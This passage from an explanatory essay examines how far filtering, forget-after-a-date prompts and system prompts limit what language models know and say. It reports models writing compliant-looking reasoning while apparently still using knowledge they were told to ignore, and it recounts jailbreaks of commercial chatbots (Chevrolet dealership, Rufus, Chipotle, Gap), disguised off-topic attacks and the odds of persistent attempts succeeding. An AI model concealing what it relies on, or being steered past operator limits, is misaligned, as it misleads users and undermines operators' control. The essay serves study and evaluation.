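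No person wrote the 16 attempts, and the two good ones may contain a trick that appears nowhere in the corpus. The new information comes from the checker, at most one bit per verdict. Learning this way can go far in a closed world such as chess. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and by playing against itself it learned to beat the strongest chess program of the time.

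Researchers disagree about how much language models gain in this way. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models without this training solved at least as many problems as models with it when given enough attempts. The training had apparently made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used much longer training and reported solutions to problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Those models were small, and Anthropic's provenance statement doesn't describe how the company trained the model that refuted the hypothesis, so it is hard to know how much rewards contributed to the October result.

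Some checkers can teach a model a fact that its developer is trying to keep out. A proof checker contains only rules of logic, but a checker that marks dates against an answer key contains the dates. If a model earns a reward whenever it happens to write 1874, it will learn when the lighthouse opened, even if the developer has filtered out every document that mentions the lighthouse.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

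Models can also pick up contingent facts that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between well-known cities and a place that the training examples called only "City 50337". One distance places the unknown city on a circle, a second usually leaves two candidates, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers then asked about the city in a fresh context, without giving the distances or letting the model reason in writing first, and the model could answer that City 50337 was Paris and name its country.

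The paper contained five such tasks. In another, the model was trained only on the results of individual coin flips and could then identify whether a coin was biased. In a third, it was trained on input-output pairs and could write the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

In later experiments for *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on pairs of invented facts of the form "A's spouse is B" and "B was born in C", with each fact in a separate document. When asked directly where A's spouse was born, the model did no better than chance. It could answer if it wrote out its reasoning, or if the two facts had appeared together in training. More worryingly, the researchers later found that models could sometimes connect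 the facts without writing out their reasoning if one of the two was a real fact from pretraining.

That may explain why City 50337 was easier. The model had already learned where Paris is, and every distance was consistent with that location. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) exploited the same tendency in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and not enough to identify him by itself, but the model took on his persona.

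These results are discouraging for a developer who deletes only the explicit statements of a fact. Suppose a filter removes every sentence that gives the lighthouse's opening date, but leaves a newspaper report from March 1924 about its fiftieth anniversary. A model that remembers the report can get the year by subtraction. It may not manage this in a quick answer, but current models usually reason before answering. The deletion still has some value, since a model has to recall the right hint and use it correctly, but testing only quick answers will overstate that value.

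A treated model may meet the strict standard for removal and still give the date, because the reference model it is compared with can also infer the date from the anniversary report. To fully remove the date, the developer would also have to delete that report, which contains some local history the model was supposed to keep. When an unwanted capability develops from a general skill, as hacking does from coding, there may be no short list of hints to delete.

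### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a cleaner test of how far a model can go beyond its training data. As Levine and colleagues describe it, a model trained only on text up to 1911 must arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Much of what Einstein needed was in print by then. Special relativity dated from 1905, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. But general relativity doesn't follow from this work the way a theorem follows from axioms. Physicists proposed other theories of gravity in the same years, and choosing between them took observations as well as mathematics.

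A good test would therefore require a prediction that the corpus didn't contain. The bending of starlight by the sun is a better choice than Mercury's 43 arcseconds, because a model could adjust a theory until it produced the known Mercury figure. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight would bend by about 0.83 arcseconds, but the finished theory gives about twice that. A model that derived the larger figure from its own equations would have corrected Einstein's prediction, the most authoritative one in its sources.

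Passing the test would show that a model can form a new physical theory from old evidence, which is more than proving a theorem somebody has already stated. It wouldn't show that models can do without experiments, since astronomers took decades to collect the evidence on Mercury. The examiners would also have to rule out leaks, and vintage models have a poor record on leaks. Even a prompt that asks for a theory of gravity based on curved spacetime would give away most of the answer.

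A failure would be much harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Stopping at 1911 would leave less text, and scanning would have garbled many of the equations. The systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are far more capable than that, but they can't be used for this test because their training data includes Einstein's work. A weaker test might be more informative for now. Levine and colleagues also suggest Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as a target, and because its central results are theorems, a proof checker could check the model's proofs.

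### The limit that remains

The data-limit claim needs to be about information instead of sentences. Let Y be a contingent fact, such as the year the lighthouse opened. Let D be everything the model has received, including its corpus, the rewards from reinforcement learning and whatever is in its context, and let A be its answer. If the model has no other source of information about the fact, then

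I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; D)

where I(Y; D) is the number of bits that D carries about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Reasoning can bring a model's answer closer to the limit on the right but can't raise it, and neither can a larger network. For a theorem the inequality has no force, because a theorem could not have been otherwise and there is no uncertainty for the data to reduce.

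A model can know a contingent fact only to the extent that something in the information it has received bears on that fact. It can also know anything that follows from that information, if it has the skill and computing time to work it out. Filtering can therefore keep the lighthouse's date from even the model best at mathematics, provided the anniversary report is also removed. Filtering is much less effective at withholding knowledge that a capable model can derive from subjects its developer wants it to learn.

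## Models told to forget everything after a date

The surest way to test how well a language model forecasts is to collect its predictions about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take years. Forecasters and finance researchers usually prefer a backtest, in which they give a system only the information available on some past date and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. This is routine for a statistical model. A researcher fits it to data up to 2005, forecasts 2006, then adds another year of data and repeats. Doing the same with a large language model would require a new pretraining run for every date. Text up to 2025 includes accounts of the 2008 crash, so if a model trained on that text "predicts" the crash from 2007 data, researchers can't tell whether the answer came from skill or memory.

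Researchers can avoid this by asking only about events after the model's training data ends, but there are few such questions. The most capable models tend to have the newest data, and comparing several models fairly requires questions about events later than all of their data. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, point out that macroeconomists have too few recent figures to draw confident statistical conclusions. Many researchers have therefore told the model to ignore what it learned about the years after a chosen date. In one prompt from that paper, the model is forbidden to use any knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002, given three economic figures from spring 2005 and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006.

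A model told to forget everything after a date is in *prompted ignorance*. A model is in *true ignorance* of an event if its training data ended before the event. For example, talkie is in true ignorance of everything after 1930, apart from what leaked into its training data. The instruction to forget is a restriction, like limiting a model to certain topics. A backtest that relies on this instruction is valid only if prompted ignorance produces the same forecasts as true ignorance.

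### Nine models and 477 questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this by giving nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' published training cutoffs fell between April 2024 and January 2025. Of the 477 questions, 201 were settled before the earliest cutoff, so the answers could have been in every model's training data. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so their answers should not have been in any model's training data. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

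The researchers used the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In one example from the study, a model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. There was no ceasefire, so the score was (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. A 45% forecast for a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by the start of 2025 scored (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025, because that ceasefire did happen.

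If an event has a true chance q given what the forecaster knows, forecasting q gives the lowest expected score, q(1 − q). For a chance of 30%, that is 0.21. Over many such questions, a forecaster can do much better only by knowing more. A very low score from a model that supposedly lacks later information is therefore suspicious, and an instruction to forget should make the model's forecasts worse if it works.

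The instruction made the models do worse on the earlier questions, whose answers they could have read, but all nine still did better on these than on the later ones. The published averages suggest that without the instruction the models scored about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, where lower is better. The instruction closed 48% of that gap, which would bring the earlier score to about 0.17.

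The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress. The remaining gaps, 0.010 for business and 0.111 for politics, imply original gaps of roughly 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had apparently learned a fair number of business outcomes too, but the instruction suppressed them more effectively. A researcher who tested the prompt on company news could easily trust it too much for elections.

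A model's economic forecasts can also draw heavily on information it was told to ignore. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data actually ended, it was right 40% of the time, although that figure can cover only a few quarters.

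In *ChatMacro* (2026), Alam, Boyle and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale. Forecasts made by prompting the model to act as if it were at a past date had been about as accurate as standard benchmarks. Such comparisons need some caution because economic conditions also change between the two periods, as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out.

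### Whether the later questions were harder

The same objection applies to the Metaculus questions. Li and colleagues checked how hard the questions were by scoring the site's human forecasters, counting only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. Lower scores are better, and the humans did almost equally well on the earlier questions (0.232) and the later ones (0.243). The instructed models matched the humans on the later questions but beat them on the earlier ones, scoring about 0.17, although the models were supposed to be working from older information.

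Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly, using no information from after January 2023, could show a gap in scores between the earlier and later questions. It would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. The human scores don't rule out this explanation, because the humans could read current news.

A second check avoids this problem by giving two models the same instruction and the same questions, from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that period, so it could have read most of the answers, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, a difference that the difficulty of the questions can't explain.

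Differences between the two models might explain the result, since they come from different companies and learned from different data. Li and colleagues reply that DeepSeek was no better when both models truly lacked the relevant knowledge (it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21). That makes a general advantage unlikely, but DeepSeek could still be better on the subjects that came up in late 2024. The main text doesn't give the number of questions in this comparison or a margin of error.

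The comparison also doesn't show what kind of later knowledge helped. The researchers stress that the questions were one to three months from each model's cutoff, but the questions fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's training data therefore included the news leading up to each event as well as the outcome. Using either would break the instruction, so the difference hardly matters for deciding whether the prompt worked, but it does matter for the claim that the models remembered the answers.

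Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. A fixed difference in ability wouldn't produce that pattern. The pattern and the human scores together make leaked knowledge the best explanation for most of the gap, though the exact figure of 52% is less certain.

A cleaner experiment would compare models that differ only in when their training data ends. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler collected them, which avoids relying on reprints' wrong publication dates. The models classified 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price.

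When the model whose training data ended the year before rated each year's headlines, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the newest model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 points. The difference measures the advantage of having read later text, in models small enough for a university to train. A 2024 model told to forget everything after 2015 could be compared with a model whose data ended in 2015, which is close to the reference-model test for removal.

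### Reasoning that obeys the instruction

Li and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before giving a probability. They had GPT-4o check the text for contradictions and for anything that nobody could have known before 2023. Human reviewers checked 36 samples and agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them. With the instruction, about 98% of the reasoning on the earlier questions contained no facts from 2023 or later, but the gap in scores remained.

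Some leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and in its reasoning it mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did that March. The forecast about Russia and Ukraine is harder to judge. In its reasoning, the model cited past wars and suggested a starting estimate of 10–20%, but its final answer was 4%. We can't tell from the text whether it made a sensible adjustment or lowered the number because it had learned the outcome in training.

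The three models with special training in reasoning produced slightly more text free of forbidden facts than the other six (98.8% against 98.2%), but had a larger gap in scores (0.097 against 0.067). Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewarded these models for both acceptable reasoning and correct answers, so they learned to write acceptable reasoning for answers they already had. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the reasoning models may instead have known more of the outcomes.

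Eliseev and Seleznev include another answer that would pass an audit. Given the prompt about interest rates, the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote that it was using only information available up to May 2002. It discussed how quickly the Federal Reserve had raised rates in the 1990s and forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, which matched the actual rate. A good economist might have reached that number by the same argument, so we can't tell from this answer alone whether the model remembered it.

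Eliseev and Seleznev test for hidden memory by changing the date in the prompt. One version gives the real date, and the other gives a date far in the future, after the model's release, but keeps the same statistics and the 2002 limit. A model that ignored everything after 2002 should produce the same range of forecasts in both versions, because the information it may use hasn't changed. None of the models they tested passed. A strange date might disturb a forecast for other reasons, so failing doesn't show how much a model remembered. They also warn that a model could pass and still be biased.

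*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) similarly put wrong dates on real economic data. All six of the 2026 models tested tended to make more pessimistic forecasts when the data was labelled as coming from a crisis, whatever period it actually came from. Two older models showed no such effect even though they could recall how markets had moved, so a model can know about a period without using that knowledge. Models can also use such knowledge without mentioning it.

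### What counts as forgetting

Prompted ignorance looks more successful in studies that grade only the answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on three kinds of questions:

| Kind of question | Example | Date limit in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that have changed | Who is the US president? | 2022 | 82.5% |
| Words with new meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | 70.0% |
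| Events affected by a later event | In what year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? | 2018 | 19.2% |

For the first and third kinds, the instruction succeeded if it changed the model's answer. For word meanings, it succeeded if it moved the definition closer to the old meaning, even slightly. The Olympics question is harder because it doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The model has to recognise that its answer depends on the pandemic, and then give the year people expected in 2018.

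Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results by asking the model to restate its date limit in a sentence, then recall relevant facts from before that date, and only then answer. They also applied a stricter standard to questions like the one about the Olympics, which required the model to choose the answer that was right for the period. By that standard, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%.

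These rates can't be compared with the 19.2% in the earlier study. With the same basic instruction and the looser standard, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of such questions in the earlier study and 56.7% in the later one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a date limit, which probably explains part of the difference. A model that doesn't know the Games moved to 2021 answers "2020" with or without the instruction, which would count as a failure to forget in the earlier study.

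The researchers also built a test from 900 historical events, with date limits up to nine years before each event. The model had to say whether the event had ever occurred, and the combined method raised Llama's average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer under a date limit was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether a model recognized that an event came after the date limit or was just inclined to answer "no".

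The studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded on about 70% of the questions about indirect effects, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. In the 2026 study, asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate, to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the model retrieve later facts. Reasoning can help a model work out what people in 2018 would have said, but neither result shows that the model's later knowledge has stopped influencing its forecasts.

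A model can correctly answer "2020" while its weights still contain the postponement, and it may even use the postponement to work out which answer the researcher wants. This is good enough for a historical role-play but not for a forecast, because remembering the outcome can move the model's probability from 15% to 4% even if its reply mentions nothing after the cutoff date.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that better prompts can't solve this. A backtest needs the answer a model would give if it had been trained only on data up to a certain date. The researcher instead gets an answer from a model that was trained on later data too and told to ignore it. If the forecasts get worse, the model may have stopped using what it knew, or it may be imitating a worse forecaster. Even if an instruction closed the whole gap in average Brier scores, it could have done so by making some forecasts too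 poor while others still drew on knowledge of the outcome.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Tests of true ignorance depend on the knowledge cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of a model's knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain that developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers. It does not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later, and it may cover only pretraining, while post-training adds newer material. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing about later events. When a system prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This does not prove that the model had seen later data, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed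 the date.

A model's knowledge also fades over several months instead of stopping on one day. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 financial questions for each month and looked for the month in which a model's accuracy settled at a lower level. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025 and reached the lower level in June 2026, four months after its stated cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy reached its lower level two months after its stated cutoff. Over the same questions, accuracy fell by 47 points for Sol and 50 for Astra, but by only 3 or 4 points for four older models that couldn't have known any of the answers. The researchers found no official cutoff for the four Qwen models they tested.

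Jia asked models about market movements and usually found that their knowledge ended earlier than the developers stated, by up to eight months. The dates can differ by months even for a single model. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025 and its training data in July 2025. *FinCutBench* also estimates February 2025, with a plausible range from July 2024 to April 2025, while Jia's method gives October 2024. The dates may differ partly because people keep writing about an event for months, so the last events before a cutoff appear in relatively few documents.

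The ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon shows the confusion this causes. Li and colleagues list it as a case of true ignorance, but it began in November 2024, before the model's listed cutoff of January 2025. The model's reasoning also referred to a report from 25 November, though that may have come from the question. Errors like this probably make the measured gap too small, because they put questions the training data covers among those it supposedly doesn't.

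Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. The weights can't contain anything from after the release date, although an operator can still add later news through the system prompt. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further and asks models for economic figures before anyone has published them, so the answers can't be checked until the figures come out.

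## A general model told to do one job, and a model trained only for that job

Many companies tell a model to hold back nearly everything it knows, much as a user might tell it to forget everything after a certain date. Suppose the gift shop at Quillan Point wants a chatbot for its website. It pays for access to a general model, which can write software and discuss medieval law, and adds a system prompt telling the model to answer only questions about stock, orders and opening hours. A visitor who asks for a computer program should get a polite refusal. The shop could instead train a small model on nothing but shop conversations. That model would be unable to write the program because it would never have learned how.

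### Chatbots that left their job

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, and noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he wanted to see how general it was, so he asked for Python code to solve the equations of fluid flow, and the chatbot wrote it. Other people soon joined in. One got the chatbot to recommend a Ford truck, and another got it to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealership did not honour that sale, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

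The software company Fullpath made the chatbot. Its chief executive learned of the trouble from an automated alert about unusual traffic, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). In a statement that appears in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts over the weekend and said that the chatbot "thwarted every attempt" and never shared dealership data. The screenshots of Python code contradict the claim that every attempt failed, unless Fullpath was counting only attempts to steal data. The company also described its product as a limited version of GPT-4. The limits were almost certainly in the instructions and checks around the model, since OpenAI did not give customers GPT-4's weights to edit.

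The chatbot did refuse many requests. Fullpath's chief executive told Gizmodo Australia that the logs showed people "were at it for hours" and that it had resisted many of their attempts. A journalist from The Autopian who tried it that Sunday could not get it to talk about anything except buying a car.

In a newer case, a user posted an answer on 6 March 2026 from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to a technical question about turning sensor readings into data for a robot. The formula was correct, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. The outlet's reporter got Rufus to compare two families of computer processor on the first try, although a reader objected that a shop assistant might reasonably answer that. When the reporter asked whether the AI bubble would burst that year, Rufus began to answer and then stopped, which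 is consistent with a separate program checking the reply as it appeared. The reporter's other attempts failed.

Tom's Hardware could not establish which model had answered. Amazon, which renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, says that a router sends each question to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom shopping model. Any of them could plausibly have known the formula, because Claude and Nova are general models and even the custom one draws on information from across the web as well as the product catalogue. It is also hard to say which questions fall outside the assistant's job, because Amazon wants it to answer questions such as what the weather is like in Rome in April.

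In the same month, Chipotle's ordering assistant, Pepper, turned out to answer complex coding questions and write Python. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* traces Pepper to 2020 and a conversation system that predates ChatGPT. An ordering script from 2020 could not have written new code, so a general language model had presumably been added since. Two developers also connected the chatbot to programming tools, so Chipotle paid for other people's coding. Chipotle stopped both uses.

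Gap's chatbot discussed sex toys and Nazi Germany, both subjects it was supposed to avoid, and its supplier, Sierra, apologised. When reporters at The Information tried chatbots at two other software firms, one advised them on how much vodka to buy for a party of 20 and the other on magic mushrooms. Both chatbots answered the first off-topic questions they were asked, without having to be tricked.

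### How a system prompt takes priority

A model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens. The system prompt usually comes first and the user's message follows, with special markers showing where each begins. The model then produces a reply with probability

p_w(reply | system prompt, conversation)

where w stands for the weights. When the gift shop edits its system prompt, it changes the text to the right of the bar. The weights stay the same, including whatever in them lets the model write Python. The model's developer may be serving a software company from the same weights at the same moment, with a different system prompt that asks for code.

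A model fresh from pretraining has not learned to obey the text at the top of its input, since its training documents often contain instructions that nobody follows. Developers therefore teach it to give that text priority in post-training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ranked the operator's system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text from web pages and other tools. They then wrote training examples in which a lower-ranked text conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and the correct reply was the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The training improved resistance to such conflicts by up to 63%, including some kinds of attack that were not in the examples. It also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

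This training changes the weights but doesn't remove any subject from them. It can't, because one model serves thousands of customers, and each forbids something different. The model learns a general tendency to favour text in one position over text in another, and it has to work out in every conversation whether a question falls within the job. A computer's operating system, by contrast, checks a user's permissions in code that the user's words can't influence.

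### How often models keep to the job

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how reliable the tendency is. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. The prompts were more careful than many businesses would write. Each set out the assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply for off-topic questions, and examples of good answers and refusals.

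Three people checked the 50 questions each assistant got within the scope of its job. Each assistant also got 3,351 factual exam questions on other subjects, first in plain form and then in disguised versions that asked for the same information. The table gives the English results for eight of the models.

| Model | Answers questions within its job | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
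|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The first column matters because a chatbot that refused everything would score 100% in the other two. Mistral's model did fairly well on disguised questions, but it also turned away more than a quarter of legitimate customers, which few shops would accept. Lei and colleagues combine the columns by averaging the two refusal rates and taking the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate:

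score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

For GPT-5, R is about 80.9 and A is about 99.1, so their harmonic mean is 89.0. This mean is low if either number is low, so a model that ignores its job can't make up for it by being helpful.

These models all date from 2025 or before, and current ones may do better. The best were already good at this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 99.2% still means that about 570 of roughly 70,000 disguised questions got through. Lei and colleagues also show Claude Opus 4 and a chat version of GPT-5 answering a coding question after further rewording, and they call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

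Refusals depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. When the researchers added a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message, Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still answered 98.3% of the questions within its job. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of legitimate questions, up from about 3%. Llama could evidently already recognise most of the disguised questions as off-topic, but the user's text had more influence than the operator's because it was closer to the reply.

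The effect of reasoning before answering varied too much between models to support a general rule. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models easier to lead astray, and the Qwen-3 models did refuse fewer plain off-topic questions on average when they reasoned (50%) than when they didn't (74%). But with reasoning, one Qwen-3 model with 30 billion parameters refused 93% of disguised questions, up from 24%, and the average refusal rate for disguised questions rose slightly.

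### A model that knows only children's stories

Eldan and Li at Microsoft Research built a different kind of model for *TinyStories* (2023) to find out how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. Ordinary small models fail at this, and one suspicion was that the variety of text on the web uses up their capacity. So Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a corpus of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they required each one to include a few randomly chosen words, and sometimes a feature such as dialogue or an unhappy ending.

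Models trained from scratch on these stories, some with fewer than 10 million parameters, could continue the opening of a new story for several paragraphs in nearly perfect grammar. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade their writing as a teacher would. Smaller models could learn grammar, but keeping the plot consistent took larger ones. The models also learned a little common sense. For example, if a girl asks for a dog and her mother says no, they could continue with her asking for a cat.

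A model trained only on stories can't do other tasks, because its training data contained no Python, tax law or lighthouse dates. A user who asks it for a program will get a sentence about a little girl in a park, or nonsense, however many times they rephrase the request.

The limits on such a model's knowledge come from its corpus, so it may also learn any unrelated facts the corpus contains. GPT-4 was trained on web text, and a stray fact could have slipped into one of the stories it wrote. A corpus of real shop conversations would contain more unrelated facts, because customers chat about their holidays, illnesses and jobs. Models trained on protein or DNA sequences cover a narrower subject, but they also learn things their developers did not ask for.

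### Why companies restrict a general model instead

A model trained only on shop conversations would also be a bad shop assistant. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon's GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* opens with typical customer questions, including what someone needs for cold-weather golf. Answering that requires knowledge of what golfers wear, how cold affects hands and batteries, and which fabrics keep out wind. Product descriptions contain some of this, but most of it comes from the same broad training data that teaches a model about everything else. Eldan and Li could limit their story models to a vocabulary of 1,500 words because they controlled both the stories and the openings that the models had to continue, but a shop can't limit its customers' vocabulary that way.

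Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a useful test of specialised models because few companies have more shopping data. Amazon first built its own language model for Rufus, after its engineers found that most ready-made models did poorly on its shopping tests, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers*, a repost of the engineers' account. By November 2025 Amazon had moved to a mixture of models, and AWS News' *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers* (2025) reports that development had become six times as fast. That figure is also advertising, since Amazon's cloud division sells access to the service that supplies those models. Amazon still kept its custom model for some kinds of question, so the specialised model remained useful.

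In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on 363 billion tokens of financial text. It also included 345 billion tokens of general text, because a model needs to train on varied text to use language well. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* reported that GPT-4, with no special training in finance, did much better than BloombergGPT on questions that required working through company accounts.

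Specialised models can outperform general ones for a time or on particular tasks, and they are often cheaper to run. But the specialised models that companies use are rarely as narrow as the story models. They are broad models with extra training in one subject, and most of what they learned in pretraining remains in the weights. A small business has even less choice. It can write a system prompt in an afternoon, and when its supplier releases a better model, it can switch to that model and keep the prompt. The drawback is that the model behind a souvenir shop's chatbot also contains knowledge of programming, pharmacy and history.

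### What follows from sharing the input

The case against relying on a system prompt can be set out in four steps.

1. A system prompt changes the text a model receives and leaves its weights as they were.
2. The user writes part of that text.
3. The weights and the whole text together determine how probable each reply is.
4. Therefore, if the user can send some message that makes a forbidden answer probable, the answer is still available to anyone who finds that message.

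The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. It would also hold for a perfectly obedient model, because no such message would exist and the "if" condition would never be met. The argument needs evidence about whether such messages exist and how hard they are to find.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical answer in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They model a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. Under that assumption, a long enough prompt can make any behaviour likely if its probability is above zero. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text, and enough evidence outweighs any fixed starting probability. Real models may not divide so neatly, and the proof puts no useful limit on how long it takes to find the prompt, which might be more than a century for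 any human or computer.

In experiments, Lei and colleagues found that such messages existed for every model they tested, and that another language model could write many of them automatically. For most of the models, finding one took little work.

The story model differs at the fourth step. The user still writes part of the input, but the model can produce a correct program only if the user's messages already contain the program or teach the model to write it. In terms of the data processing inequality, a user who doesn't know a fact can't supply the missing bits by rephrasing the question. A general model already has those bits in its weights, so the user only needs to find wording that gets past the prompt.

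### The arithmetic of persistence

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a user who tries once will almost always fail. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. But if the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is only 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

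| Chance per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |

Better training for priority moves a system down the rows and account bans move it to the left, but neither reduces the chance of a successful attack to zero. The International AI Safety Report's figure of a roughly even chance of success in ten attempts would correspond to about 6.7% per attempt. At that rate, a ban after 20 attempts would still let three in four such attackers through.

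Real providers don't count to 20. They look for signs of abuse, and each failed attempt carries some risk of a ban. If that risk is d, the chance of succeeding before the ban comes is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

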